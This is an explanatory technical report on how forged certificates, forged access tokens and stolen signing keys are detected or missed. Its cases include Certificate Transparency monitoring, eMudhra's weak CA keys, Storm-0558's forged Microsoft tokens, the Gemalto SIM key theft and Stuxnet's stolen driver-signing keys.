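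A public log does not expose a forged certificate if nobody reads the entries, as happened with certificates for a service run by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. The service, at the address 1.1.1.1, turns site names into network addresses. Cloudflare found that Fina, a Croatian CA, had issued twelve certificates covering 1.1.1.1 without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. The first news reports had mentioned three. The certificates were in public logs, but they attracted no attention until early September 2025, when outsiders raised them on a mailing list and with Cloudflare directly. By then, the first had been public for about a year and a half.

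Cloudflare runs CT logs and sells customers alerts about new certificates, but it missed these. It said that its alerts did not work for certificates issued to IP addresses, and that it had not switched on alerts for all its domains because it manages too many names for staff to review every notice by hand. Fina said that it had made the certificates for internal tests and had typed the wrong address. Cloudflare found no sign of misuse. Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not trust Fina's root, but Microsoft's systems did, which put Windows users at risk.

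In a 2023 attack, somebody intercepted traffic to jabber.ru, a Russian messaging service hosted in Germany, for months, using valid certificates from Let's Encrypt, the largest CA on the web. The operators discovered it when one of the attacker's certificates expired and a connection failed, although the certificates had been in the logs all along. A contributor to the *certificate transparency* Google Group pointed out that CT would not have alerted the service's users, because the attacker's certificates were correctly logged. A user's software can check that a certificate's receipts are valid, but only the service's operators know which certificates they ordered.

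Monitoring means comparing the certificates logged for an organisation's domain names with the certificates it ordered. This works best for an organisation that has few names and orders certificates in a predictable way, unlike Cloudflare, which has many names and orders certificates unpredictably.

The logs don't help against a thief who has a site's own private key, because he can show browsers the genuine certificate and needs no new one. They can still help identify a leaked key. Ferry and Valadon (2026), in *private key leaks*, describe computing the public key from a leaked private key and searching the logs for certificates that contain it. An investigator can then learn whose key it is and whether it is still in use, but not whether a thief is using it.

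### Eight keys of at most eight bits

On 17 October 2026, a researcher told the browser makers that the private keys of eight intermediate certificates at eMudhra, an Indian CA, were compromised. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered all eight on a laptop in less than a second, without having to steal them.

The keys were for elliptic-curve signatures, in which a private key is a number, d, and the public key is the result of adding a fixed starting point on the curve to itself d times, using a special rule for addition. Computing the public key from d is easy, but recovering d from the public key is impractical when d is a random number of about 116 digits, as it should have been on P-384, the curve eMudhra used. But eMudhra's eight keys were 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. These have between 3 and 8 digits in binary, so Helme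 only had to try 1, 2, 3 and so on until the result matched the public key in the certificate, which takes at most 255 attempts. The public keys passed all the routine format checks because a point produced by a tiny number is as valid as any other.

Anyone who tried this after the keys were made in April 2025 could have issued certificates for any website. Six of the eight keys were for website certificates, and the other two were for signing software, which CT does not cover. Chrome blocked the intermediates on the evening of the report, and Firefox did so a few hours later. Chrome's team also searched the logs and found no website certificates issued under those six keys, so no forged one could have passed Chrome's default checks.

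That is strong evidence about browsers but almost no evidence about other software, because an attacker who didn't intend to fool a browser had no reason to log a forged certificate. Helme lists common tools that developers and servers use to fetch files, including curl, git, Python and Java. By default, these tools trust a list of CAs stored on the computer and check neither revocation nor SCTs. A forged certificate could have let an attacker replace a program while one of them was downloading it. Revoking the intermediates didn't protect these tools, because each needed a new list of CAs.

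*Compromised TLS Certificates* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an Ars Technica report saying that the most immediate threat involved VPNs, which carry a user's traffic to another network through an encrypted tunnel. People often rely on VPNs in countries where the government intercepts traffic. The attacker must be positioned between the user and the VPN server, which a government can arrange. A café or university network could do the same to the people connected to it.

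According to *cas are issuing broken certificates again* (2025), Chrome, Firefox and Edge stop enforcing CT once they are 70 days out of date. They do this because logs open and close over time, and an old browser would reject good certificates recorded in new logs it didn't recognise. As a result, a browser that hasn't been updated for three months can accept a forged certificate that was never logged.

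### Forging the receipts

CT moves some of the trust from the CAs to the logs, and the logs also depend on signing keys. RFC 6962 lets a log sign with either RSA, using a key of at least 2,048 bits, or elliptic-curve signatures on the curve P-256. In practice, the logs that browsers recognise use P-256, which Chrome is about to stop accepting in CAs.

An attacker with a log's private key could sign SCTs on his own computer, but browsers also require a CA's signature on the certificate. He would therefore also need a CA's key, or control of a CA's systems, as the DigiNotar intruder had. Without any log keys, he would have to submit his certificate to real logs, where the victim could find it. But if he also had the keys of two logs run by different organisations, he could sign both SCTs himself. Chrome would find a valid chain and two valid SCTs and load the page, even though no log contained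 the certificate and monitors had nothing to report. Chrome's random lookups might catch the certificate in a mass attack, but probably not in an attack on a handful of people.

Google has published two such keys on purpose. Some apps outside Chrome run their own CT checks using Google's log lists, and those that do not update in time will stop recognising any current log. Google's *Certificate Transparency* documentation describes two "mimics" added to the lists for these apps as a last resort. The mimics log nothing, and developers can download their private keys and sign whatever SCTs they need. In the thread *Upcoming changes for 3p applications relying on Chrome's CT Log Lists*, one developer asked for a third mimic because some apps may have copied Chrome's rule that longer-lived certificates need SCTs from three logs. In an app that accepts the mimics, the CT check will succeed without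 showing that the certificate was logged. Chrome's own list does not include the mimics.

Log keys can be stolen, too. In May 2020 DigiCert reported that intruders had gained access to the key of one of its logs, CT2, through a flaw in server management software. DigiCert thought the intruders had not realised they could access the key, because they were using the machines to run other services. Browsers had to stop accepting new SCTs from the log. But a cut-off date is a weak remedy if a thief uses the key, because the thief can backdate new SCTs. The only way to clear a certificate with a suspiciously old SCT is to find it in the log.

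### What is known about P-256

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), citing the AI companies' findings, told operators of national security systems to move at once to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other US agencies added that the advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat". Neither document said which method was affected.

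Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) sets Chrome's March deadline for P-256 CA keys a day later, and Windows Forum's *Microsoft Edge and WebView2 to Distrust P-256 CA Certificate Chains* (2026) gives the same date for Edge. Mozilla has set no deadline, although some accounts attribute this one to it as well. AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) carries a Reuters report in which Mozilla said it was working with CAs on alternatives and was not providing a cut-off. Rudra (2026), in *Mozilla Is Fast-Tracking Post-Quantum Encryption in Firefox to Keep You Protected*, adds that Mozilla will consult the affected CAs before it publishes a plan.

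The logs provide the best measure of how much has to change. Hurst used them to estimate that about 23% of unexpired certificates depend on a P-256 CA key, close to Chrome's figure of 25%. Chrome trusts 340 CA certificates with such keys, belonging to eight companies, and one of them, at Google's CA, issued 65% of the affected website certificates. Nearly all of these website certificates will expire before the deadline.

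No public statement says that anyone can forge a P-256 signature. *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from an unnamed "reliable source" that P-256 was broken. Schneier said he did not know the details, and he warned that cryptographers call a system broken when it is weaker than its designers intended, even if nobody can exploit the weakness in practice. Martin's publication could not confirm the account. According to Reuters, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the discoveries. The US standards institute NIST has confirmed part of this, saying it assessed research results reported by Anthropic. *Where else does P-256 live?* (Hurst, 2026) notes that NIST's statement does not name a curve.

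Apart from the announcements and the rumour, there is much informed guesswork. The NSA told organisations to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, takes this as a sign that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, is more careful, noting that the NSA usually recommends only one method of each type, so leaving one out need not mean that it is insecure. P-256 has been off the NSA's list since 2015. Hurst infers from Chrome's choice of target that an attack exists but is expensive. A CA key can sign for any site, so attacking one would be worth the expense, whereas a cheap attack would have forced Chrome to act against P-256 keys in every certificate. That seems the most reasonable explanation of Chrome's haste, but it is inferred from one company's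 behaviour.

Hurst judges which keys are worth attacking by how much they sign for and how long they last. By that test, log keys should rank high. Google runs several of the logs, but its announcement covers CA keys and does not mention log keys. Valsorda, who also runs logs, wrote that he was preparing stronger signatures wherever he had the authority, but his post does not mention log keys either. Under RFC 6962, logs could switch to RSA without a new standard, but SCTs would be larger, because an RSA signature takes at least 256 bytes and a P-256 signature takes 64.

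The omission may matter less than it seems, because after March an attacker who could compute P-256 keys would still need a CA's signature of another type before Chrome or Edge accepted a certificate, and forged SCTs don't supply one. But with forged SCTs, a second break-in like the one at DigiNotar could leave no public trace, even if the CA's own keys were strong.

The change to CA keys also does not yet change the sites' own keys. According to figures Reuters cites, slightly more than half of the certificates issued in November contained a P-256 public key. Anyone who could compute the matching private key for one of these certificates could impersonate the site using its genuine certificate, and no new entry would appear in the logs.

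### Making the log part of the certificate

Post-quantum signatures are large. A site today typically sends a browser five signatures: one on its certificate, one on the intermediate certificate, two in SCTs and one to prove that it holds its private key. Together these take 320 bytes with P-256 and 12,100 bytes with ML-DSA-44, one of the smaller post-quantum replacements. Merkle Tree Certificates, a design that engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force are finishing, avoid most of this data by combining the issuing and logging of certificates, which CT keeps separate.

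Under CT, a CA signs a certificate and a log records it. Under the new design, the CA keeps a log of everything it issues, arranged as a Merkle tree, and never signs certificates individually. It adds an entry containing the shop's name and public key to the tree, along with entries for many other sites, and signs the root of a part of the tree that covers them all. Other parties, called cosigners, check that the CA has only added to the log, and they sign as well. The shop's certificate consists of its entry, an inclusion proof and these signatures. A name and key that aren't in the log have no inclusion proof, so they cannot become a certificate.

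Browsers can receive recent roots in their regular updates, which lets a site send a shorter version of the certificate, with the inclusion proof and no CA signature. For a tree of 2^23 (about eight million) entries, the proof takes 23 digests of 32 bytes each, or 736 bytes. A site would get the longer version immediately and the shorter one typically a couple of hours later (Ristić, 2026, *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*).

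A thief with the CA's key could still sign a private tree containing a forged entry. To get it past a browser, he would also need the cosigners' signatures, and an honest cosigner would refuse to sign a tree that did not continue the public one. The cosigners guard against two versions of one log, as long as the thief doesn't have their keys too. Someone still has to read the public tree to find forged entries, because one that the CA logged there, like Fina's, would also get an inclusion proof.

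Ristić expects these certificates to last no more than seven days, a limit Apple has already announced for its own software. Even programs that never check revocation would then soon reject a forged one, because it would have expired. But monitors and sites would have less time to react. A monitor that reads the log once a week could find the forgery after the attack had ended, and a site that renews on the fourth day would have only three days to fix a failed renewal.

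Google says that the first Merkle Tree Certificates should be available very early in 2027. Ferreira (2026) reports in *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* that Cloudflare will move to them during that year. The older kind will stay in use because old browsers and tools such as curl cannot read the new one. *Post-Quantum HTTPS Authentication Roadmap* (Benjamin and DeBlasio, 2026) describes four stages for Chromium, the first of which adds the new options without removing any old ones. As long as a browser accepts both, an attacker can choose the weaker. Valsorda makes the same point about replacing signatures in general, that the change fully protects nobody until the last vulnerable key is no longer trusted.

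## How did the forged tokens of Storm-0558 come to light?

The US State Department found the intrusion in June 2023, when it noticed an unexpected application opening its staff's mailboxes. Its analysts could not tell that the access tokens were forged. Microsoft, whose mail service had accepted the tokens, took another ten days to work out that the group it called Storm-0558 was signing them with one of Microsoft's own keys.

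A forged web certificate normally has to appear in a public log before a browser will accept it, but access tokens have no such log. A token is sent only to the service it gives access to, so any trace of the forgery had to be in that service's records.

### A consumer key that opened office mail

Microsoft has separate identity systems for consumers, such as Hotmail users, and for organisations. Each has its own signing keys, and a key from one is not supposed to give access to accounts in the other. The stolen key dated from 2016 and belonged to the consumer system. It was due for retirement in March 2021 but still worked in 2023. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft had replaced its consumer keys by hand, and infrequently, until it stopped in 2021 after a large cloud outage linked to that process. Microsoft also had no alert to tell staff how old the active keys were.

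The key opened organisations' mail because of a misunderstanding between developers. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains that in September 2018 the company began publishing both systems' public keys in a shared list, for applications that serve both kinds of customer. These applications had to check both that a token's signature matched a key on the list and that the key belonged to the right system for the account. Microsoft's software library checked only the signature, but the developers of the mail service, which moved to the shared list in 2022, assumed that it checked the system too.

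Suppose a token identifies its bearer as an ambassador at the State Department and is signed with the consumer key. The mail server finds the matching public key on the list, verifies the signature and opens the mailbox. A complete check would reject the token, because the consumer system does not manage the State Department's accounts.

With the key and this flaw, Storm-0558 could open almost any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service. It chose 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the US. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Microsoft told the Board that the group seemed to weigh what it wanted to learn against the risk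 of detection.

Storm-0558 signed the tokens with its own program, which Microsoft later obtained, so Microsoft's signing system had no record of them.

### Big Yellow Taxi

When somebody reads or downloads mail, Exchange Online can create a record called MailItemsAccessed. The record gives the time, the mailbox, the network address of the connection, identifiers for the messages or folder, and an identifier for the application that made the request. It does not include the text of the messages.

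The server records that mail was opened after it has accepted the token, so a forged token leads to the same record as a genuine one. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tested whether the intruders could have avoided creating this record. It could not forge a token without the key, so it used genuine tokens and copied mail through the same programming interface as Storm-0558. It concluded that the intruders could not have read the mail without generating MailItemsAccessed data.

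The State Department's security team had spent three years dealing with unusual access to mailboxes. It used mailbox access records to list every application that accessed its mail and learn how each normally behaved. Its own alert rules, including one it called "Big Yellow Taxi", then flagged departures from that behavior.

Suppose that for months only Outlook on an official's office computer and the mail program on her phone have opened her mailbox. One night a third application opens 200 messages. Its token is valid and names the right user, but a rule of this kind still raises an alert because the application is not on the list.

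Chrome's pinning caught the forged Google certificate in 2011 in a similar way, by comparing a validly signed certificate with a list of the keys Google expected. But Google knew exactly which keys its sites used, whereas an unfamiliar application accessing a mailbox may just be new software, and Big Yellow Taxi had raised false alarms before.

On 15 June 2023 the State Department's analysts noticed anomalies in access to its mail, and on Friday 16 June they received several "Big Yellow Taxi" alerts. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, FBI directs enhanced monitoring for Exchange Outlook Online APT* reports that the records contained unexpected values in two fields that identify the application, "ClientAppID" and "AppID". The activity could still have been innocent. The team rated it a moderate event and contacted Microsoft that Friday, before a holiday weekend. By Monday the team knew that an intruder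 had accessed six accounts, including some belonging to people preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing.

### From strange access to a stolen key

The alerts showed that someone was reading the mail but not how they had got in. Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or broken into users' devices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, following Microsoft's early advice, suspected that the intruders were copying tokens from victims' iPhones and other devices, and spent two days collecting as many of these devices as it could. Collecting them did not help, because the intruders were making their own tokens.

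Storm-0558 entered six more State Department accounts between 21 and 24 June, after the department had raised the alarm. The US government obtained a copy of the disk from a server the group had rented from an American company, and the State Department found one more compromised account by analyzing the copy.

On 26 June Microsoft discovered that its identity system had not issued the tokens. The signatures came from the 2016 key, which was no longer supposed to sign anything. The key was also meant only for consumer accounts, yet the tokens gave access to organisations' accounts. By the end of the next day, Microsoft was highly confident that someone had stolen the key and forged the tokens.

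Microsoft's own system was not signing with a key this old, so investigators could treat every token signed with it as forged and search the logs for more. If the group had stolen a key in current use, genuine and forged tokens would have been signed with the same key, and Microsoft would have needed another way to tell them apart.

The Cyber Safety Review Board says Microsoft withdrew the key on 24 June, two days before the date it gives for the discovery, and does not explain the difference. By 27 June Microsoft had also cleared stored data that might have kept old tokens working. Storm-0558 tried to sign new tokens with the withdrawn key, and those attempts helped Microsoft establish which accounts the group had been able to enter. Almost immediately, the group also began sending phishing messages to try to get back into the same mailboxes, which suggests that it had lost its access.

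### How narrow the margin was

The State Department told the FBI that the intruders had been in its mailboxes since 13 June, so the department noticed them within about two days. The Commerce Department learned that it was a victim only when Microsoft told it on 23 June. Microsoft at first reported that the group had accessed the department's data on 21 June, but audit logs it later provided dated the first access to 6 June, more than two weeks before the notification.

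The MailItemsAccessed records came with the State Department's premium G5 licence. The Board found that few other victims, if any, had bought similar logging. Microsoft turned it on for them after the intrusion but could not supply earlier records, because it had not collected them for customers without the licence. British investigators therefore couldn't verify what Microsoft told them about earlier activity in the victims' mailboxes.

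The licence would not have been enough without analysis of the records. The Board heard that few organisations analysed these records in detail because there were so many, and that smaller organisations would find it difficult to do so. The joint advisory *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (CISA and FBI, 2023) credits the detection to the enhanced logs and the department's baseline of normal activity.

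Even the start date of the intrusion is uncertain. Microsoft gives it as 15 May, but it normally kept the relevant logs for 30 days, so when the State Department called, the logs would have gone back only to about that date. Microsoft found that the first malicious activity in the May logs came soon after the group set up its servers, which is some evidence that the intrusion began in May but does not rule out earlier access from other servers.

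Investigators were also lucky in the servers the group used. Microsoft said Storm-0558 had used better-hidden networks in the past, and believed an earlier disruption had forced the group onto simpler equipment, which was easier to identify once someone was looking. The group sometimes used servers near its targets, probably to make its connections look ordinary.

Telling the victims was difficult too. Some took Microsoft's notices for spam and ignored them. Congressman Bacon received an email asking him to change his password, thought it might be a fraud, and changed the password without using the link. A new password would not have kept Storm-0558 out while the key still worked. About a month later, the FBI told him that someone had broken into his account.

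### Nobody noticed the theft

All of this evidence concerns the use of the key, and nobody noticed its theft. When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft was still investigating 46 hypotheses about how the theft happened, including that an insider had copied the key when it was created and that someone had used a quantum computer to compute it from public information.

In September 2023 Microsoft announced how Storm-0558 had probably obtained the key. When a consumer signing system crashed in April 2021, the computer saved a copy of the program's memory, called a crash dump. Microsoft wrote that the dump had contained the key by mistake and that staff had moved the dump to a less protected network used for debugging. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer with access to that network.

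But Microsoft had not found a crash dump containing the key. It realised soon after publication that its account was wrong and told the Board so in November, but did not correct the post until March 2024. Its leading hypothesis remained that the key had left the signing system through an operational error and that the group had then accessed the key through the engineer's account.

Storm-0558 did break into the engineer's account, between April and August 2021. The engineer worked for Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft had bought in 2020, and was using a device that the group had apparently compromised before the purchase. The group captured one of the engineer's login tokens, used it to enter Microsoft's corporate network, and looked for documents about identity systems. Microsoft connects this break-in with the stolen key mainly because it knows of no other intrusion by the group. It has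 no log of the key being copied and, according to SecurityWeek, blamed its log retention policies for the lack of evidence.

Some later accounts make the theft sound more settled than it is. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft NIST guide, describes the key as "inadvertently exposed". This fits Microsoft's leading hypothesis, but Microsoft has published no proof. If the group took the key in 2021, it had the key for about two years before anyone noticed. The Board also considered it unresolved whether the group had taken other keys.

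### Matching each token to a record of its issue

The State Department's rule flagged unusual behaviour, so an intruder who used a familiar application and read mail at a normal pace might not have triggered it. A more direct check is whether the identity provider issued the token that the mail server accepted.

Suppose the identity provider numbers its tokens and has issued 501 to Ana, 502 to Ben and 503 to Carla. The mail server has accepted 501, 503 and 777. There is no record of 777, so it is a forgery, even if its signature is valid. If the thief numbered a forged token 502 but named Ana in it, it would not match the record, which names Ben. An exact copy of Ben's token would pass, but it would open only Ben's account and only until it expired. To get around the check entirely, the thief would have to add a false entry to the database of issued tokens, which the signing key does not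 let them do.

Fox-IT made this kind of comparison at DigiNotar, checking the certificates that browsers asked about against those the company had issued. Microsoft both issued and accepted the tokens, so it could have made the comparison without publishing anything.

The problem had arisen before. In December 2020 investigators discovered that intruders had spread malicious software through the products of SolarWinds, a company with thousands of customers, including US government agencies. In some of the victims' networks, the intruders took over administrator accounts for Active Directory Federation Services, Microsoft software that organisations use to issue login statements for other services. They used the signing certificates they found there to forge statements in a format called SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language), which serves much the same purpose as the tokens described above.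 The forged statements indicated that a user had already logged in, so the services did not ask for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

In a case like this, the victim's own login server can log the statements it issues, and the cloud service can log those it accepts. A login at the cloud service with no matching entry in the login server's log points to a forgery. However, the victim has to collect records from both systems, and an intruder with administrator rights on the login server may be able to change its log, as the DigiNotar intruder did with the CA's records. Galluzzo and Regenscheid write that in many real cases of forged or stolen tokens, monitoring account activity and studying logs were the only means of detection.

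A service can also look up each token before accepting it, a check called stateful validation that both reveals forgeries and stops them. Google rebuilt its identity system to work this way as far as possible after Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign that broke into Google and dozens of other companies. Google's researchers have since linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind that campaign, so Google was apparently responding to some of the same people well over a decade before they used Microsoft's key.

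The main argument against stateful validation is practical. Galluzzo and Regenscheid note that engineers have traditionally considered central lookups too slow for large distributed systems, and that the method usually does not work between organisations. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends it for a cloud company's own services but says it is not possible for outside services that rely on the company's logins.

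The Board also describes a less demanding check, in which some cloud companies put private data in each token and raise an alert when a token lacks it. A thief who studies genuine tokens may learn to copy the data, so the method may miss some forgeries. Even so, the Board thought that Microsoft would probably have detected or stopped this attack on its own if it had had an alert for tokens that did not match the way it made them.

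### What Microsoft has changed

Microsoft fixed the validation flaw within days and updated its library to check that a key belongs to the right identity system. The update protects only applications that use the library, so a team that writes its own checks could repeat the mail developers' mistake. According to TechTarget, Microsoft's first progress report, in September 2024, said that its standard libraries covered more than 73% of the tokens that Entra, its identity system for organisations, issued for Microsoft applications. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (April 2025) puts the figure at 90%, and its *Secure Future Initiative what's new*, which summarises the November 2025 report, puts it above 94%.

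The company has also moved its token signing keys into hardware security modules and now replaces them automatically, which limits how long a stolen key stays useful. By April 2025 it had moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, which keep a program's memory encrypted while it runs. By November it had also moved about 95% of the signing machines for Entra. Microsoft says these changes help against the methods it suspects Storm-0558 used, but it can't show that it has blocked the actual method because it doesn't know what that was.

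Less public detail is available about matching tokens to records of their issue. Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative identity overview* lists stateful validation as an objective, partly to detect forged tokens. The November 2025 summary reports "high coverage for critical tokens" but doesn't give a percentage or define "critical". Both details would be useful because a forger can choose which kind of token to make.

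Customers no longer need the costlier licence to see when someone has opened their mail. Microsoft announced this change soon after the intrusion, and in March 2024 the Board wrote that the company had charged extra for detailed logs "until recently". Small organisations still have to find time to read the logs, or pay someone else to.

Microsoft has also expanded its monitoring. Its *Securing our future* (2026), published in July, reports more than 350 detection rules, over 100 of them added in the past year. The company says it is moving from rules that recognise known attacks to rules that look for unusual behaviour, which is how the State Department caught Storm-0558. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives of its Secure Future Initiative as having met their target, three more as near completion and twelve as having made significant progress.

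Microsoft now aims to keep its security logs for at least two years. That would barely have been long enough to help with the 2016 key. If the group took the key during the 2021 break-in, two-year logs would no longer have covered April, May and most of June of that year by the time Microsoft discovered the forgery. The Board recommended keeping records of access to a signing key for as long as the key is in use and for at least two years after it expires, which here would have meant keeping them from 2016.

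## Can a stolen key be used without anyone noticing?

A stolen key can be used without anyone noticing. A thief who has recorded encrypted traffic may be able to decrypt it with a stolen key on their own computer, without sending anything to anyone. Software signed with a stolen key reaches other people's computers, but those computers normally don't report this to the key's owner. And if a service keeps no record of who reads its data, an impostor with a stolen key can read that data without leaving any evidence for investigators.

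### Reading old traffic at home

Before a browser and a website exchange private data, they agree on a session secret, a number they then use to encrypt everything else. For years, one common way to do this was RSA key exchange, in which the server's long-term key protects the session secret. Suppose a webmail server uses the same toy numbers as Alice's signatures, publishing 33 and 3 and keeping 7 secret.

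1. The browser picks a session secret, 8. It raises 8 to the 3rd power, which gives 512, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 17.
2. The server raises 17 to the 7th power, which gives 410,338,673, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 8.
3. Both sides now encrypt their messages with 8.

An eavesdropper who records the 17 and the encrypted messages can't read them. But if he steals the server's key two years later, he can repeat step 2 on his own computer, get 8 and decrypt the whole session. By then the server may not exist. He presents nothing to anybody, so a relying party has nothing to check or record.

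Bartle and Aviram (2023) write in *Deprecating RSA and FFDH(E)*, a draft internet standard, that RSA key exchange "offers no forward secrecy, by construction". Forward secrecy means that stealing a long-term key does not expose earlier sessions. To achieve it, both sides usually generate new secrets for every session and delete them afterwards.

In a toy version, everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23. The browser picks a secret number, 3, raises 5 to the 3rd power to get 125, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 10. The server picks its own secret number, 9, does the same with the 9th power and sends 11. It signs the 11 with its long-term key so that the browser knows where the number came from. The browser then raises 11 to the 3rd power, divides by 23 and gets a remainder of 20. The server raises 10 to the 9th power, divides by 23 and also gets a remainder of 20. Both sides now have the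 same session secret, 20, without either having sent it.

A thief who has recorded the 10 and the 11 gains nothing from stealing the long-term key later, because that key only signed the exchange. He would have to work out the 3 or the 9, which takes a moment with numbers this small and is impractical with real ones. (If somebody did find a fast way to do that, recorded traffic would become readable without any theft.)

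Forward secrecy means that to read new sessions, the thief has to place himself between the browser and the server while they are talking. He sends the browser a number of his own instead of the 11, signs it with the stolen key, and runs a second exchange with the real server. The browser has then received a number the server never sent, and the server is connected to the thief's machine instead of the user's. Someone could notice either of these, but probably won't, because the certificate is genuine and the browser shows no warning.

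TLS 1.3, the current version of the web's encryption standard, has no RSA key exchange (Rescorla, 2026, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*). The previous version, TLS 1.2, allowed it until *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in TLS 1.2 and DTLS 1.2* (Aviram) deprecated it. Neither change protects sessions recorded under the old method.

### The SIM card keys

The best-known keys reportedly stolen for this purpose are those in mobile phone SIM cards. Every SIM card holds a secret key, called Ki, and the phone company keeps a copy. When a phone connects, the network sends it a random number. The SIM card and the phone company each combine that number with Ki to produce the key that encrypts the call. An eavesdropper who has recorded the random number and the call, and who later gets Ki, can compute the same key and decrypt the call. Ki stays the same for the life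 of the card, so one stolen Ki can be used to decrypt every call recorded this way from that card.

Citing secret documents supplied by Edward Snowden, The Intercept (2015) reported that the British intelligence agency GCHQ had broken into Gemalto's network with help from the American NSA. Gemalto made about two billion SIM cards a year, more than any other company. The documents also describe how GCHQ intercepted files of keys that SIM makers were sending to phone companies, sometimes by email with weak encryption or none. In one two-week trial in early 2010, GCHQ got 85,000 keys by searching six email addresses.

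The agencies could already record calls with antennas on embassy roofs, but encryption on newer networks made the recordings hard to read. They could also jam those networks to force nearby phones onto the older 2G system, then trick the phones into connecting to a fake tower. According to The Intercept, this leaves traces that another country's security experts might detect, whereas someone with the keys only has to listen. Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union compared key theft to a time machine, because an agency could decrypt calls it had recorded before it had any interest in the caller. Sophos' *How the Great SIM Heist could have been avoided* (2015) also drew attention to these old calls.

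Gemalto knew nothing about the operation until The Intercept called. Its security team then started looking, and at first found no trace of it. Six days after the article appeared, Gemalto (2015) said that an operation by the two agencies "probably happened". It had detected two sophisticated attacks in the summer of 2010, one on the office network at a French site and one using fake Gemalto emails to a customer, but could not tell at the time who was behind them.

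The company denied that the agencies could have stolen keys on a massive scale. It said the intruders had reached only its office networks, where it did not store SIM keys, and that by 2010 it was already sending keys to most customers through a secure system. It had never sold cards to four of the twelve phone companies in the documents, including the Somali one from which GCHQ reportedly took 300,000 keys. It also said stolen keys would work only on 2G networks.

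The leaked documents partly support the point about secure transfers. GCHQ's method had failed against Pakistani networks, and Gemalto confirmed that its customers there used the secure system. The point about 2G is weaker. Gemalto argued that someone with the keys to a 3G or 4G card could not spy because they could not connect to the network, but eavesdroppers don't need to connect. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, had told The Intercept nearly the opposite of what Gemalto argued. He said that spies can use other weaknesses in 2G, so the keys would be essential on the newer networks. Windows Central's *Gemalto denies 'massive theft' of SIM card encryption keys* quotes a second article in The Intercept, in which security researchers said that the company had "dramatically underplayed" the attack.

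Gemalto added that most 2G cards in the countries concerned were prepaid and lasted only three to six months. That limits how long a stolen key is useful for new calls, but the key can still decrypt calls recorded in those months for as long as somebody keeps the recordings.

The number of keys that came from Gemalto itself is still disputed, but there is less dispute about detection. Gemalto noticed intruders in 2010 without connecting them to SIM keys, and neither its statement nor The Intercept's report mentions anyone noticing a key in use. The public learned of the theft about five years later, through a leak.

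### Signed drivers that crashed

Use of a stolen signing key can also go unnoticed if the computers that check its signatures don't report them. When a software company releases a program for Windows, it signs a digest of the program, and each customer's computer verifies the signature locally. Browsers require public logs for website certificates, but no such log covers signed software. Thousands of computers may therefore check signatures made with a stolen key without the key's owner seeing any of them.

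The signatures can also remain valid after the certificate expires. If a timestamping service certifies when a developer signed a program, Windows keeps accepting the signature unless the CA revokes the certificate. This rule keeps old programs working properly after their makers' certificates expire, but it also benefits signed malware.

Stuxnet, a worm that sabotaged industrial equipment and mostly infected computers in Iran, used drivers signed with stolen keys. A driver is a program that runs deep inside the operating system, and Stuxnet's drivers hid its files and inserted its code into other programs. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* gives most of these dates:

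| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 June 2009 | First recorded infection, by a version with an unsigned driver |
| 25 January 2010 | Attackers sign a driver with a key belonging to Realtek, a Taiwanese chip company |
| 23 March 2010 | First recorded infection by a version with signed drivers |
| 17 June 2010 | VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian antivirus company, reports the worm |
| 16 July 2010 | The CA Verisign revokes Realtek's certificate |
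| 17 July 2010 | The antivirus company ESET finds another driver, signed with a key belonging to JMicron |
| 22 July 2010 | Verisign revokes JMicron's certificate |

The report came 143 days after the first known signature and 86 days after the first recorded infection with signed drivers. Chappell's *The MRXCLS.SYS Malware Loader* dates the signature to 26 January, which makes no real difference. The infection dates come from the worm, because each copy carried a list of the computers it had passed through. Symantec could read only the copies it had collected, so there may have been earlier infections.

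Crashes led to the discovery of Stuxnet. In Kaspersky's interview *The Man Who Found Stuxnet* (2011), Sergey Ulasen says he was working at VirusBlokAda when a customer in Iran complained that computers kept crashing and restarting. He first suspected a bad Windows setting or a clash between programs, but changed his mind when he heard that computers with a fresh copy of Windows were doing it too. He then connected to one of the infected machines and found the worm.

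The drivers' signatures were valid, and Ulasen's team did not agree that someone had stolen the certificate until they had taken the worm apart and found that it used Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed. Realtek, which owned the key, would learn of the theft from outsiders. The team tried to tell both Realtek and Microsoft but got no proper response from either.

The signatures don't fully explain why Stuxnet stayed hidden. Nobody reported the 2009 version for almost a year even though its driver was unsigned, but that version probably infected far fewer computers than the signed ones.

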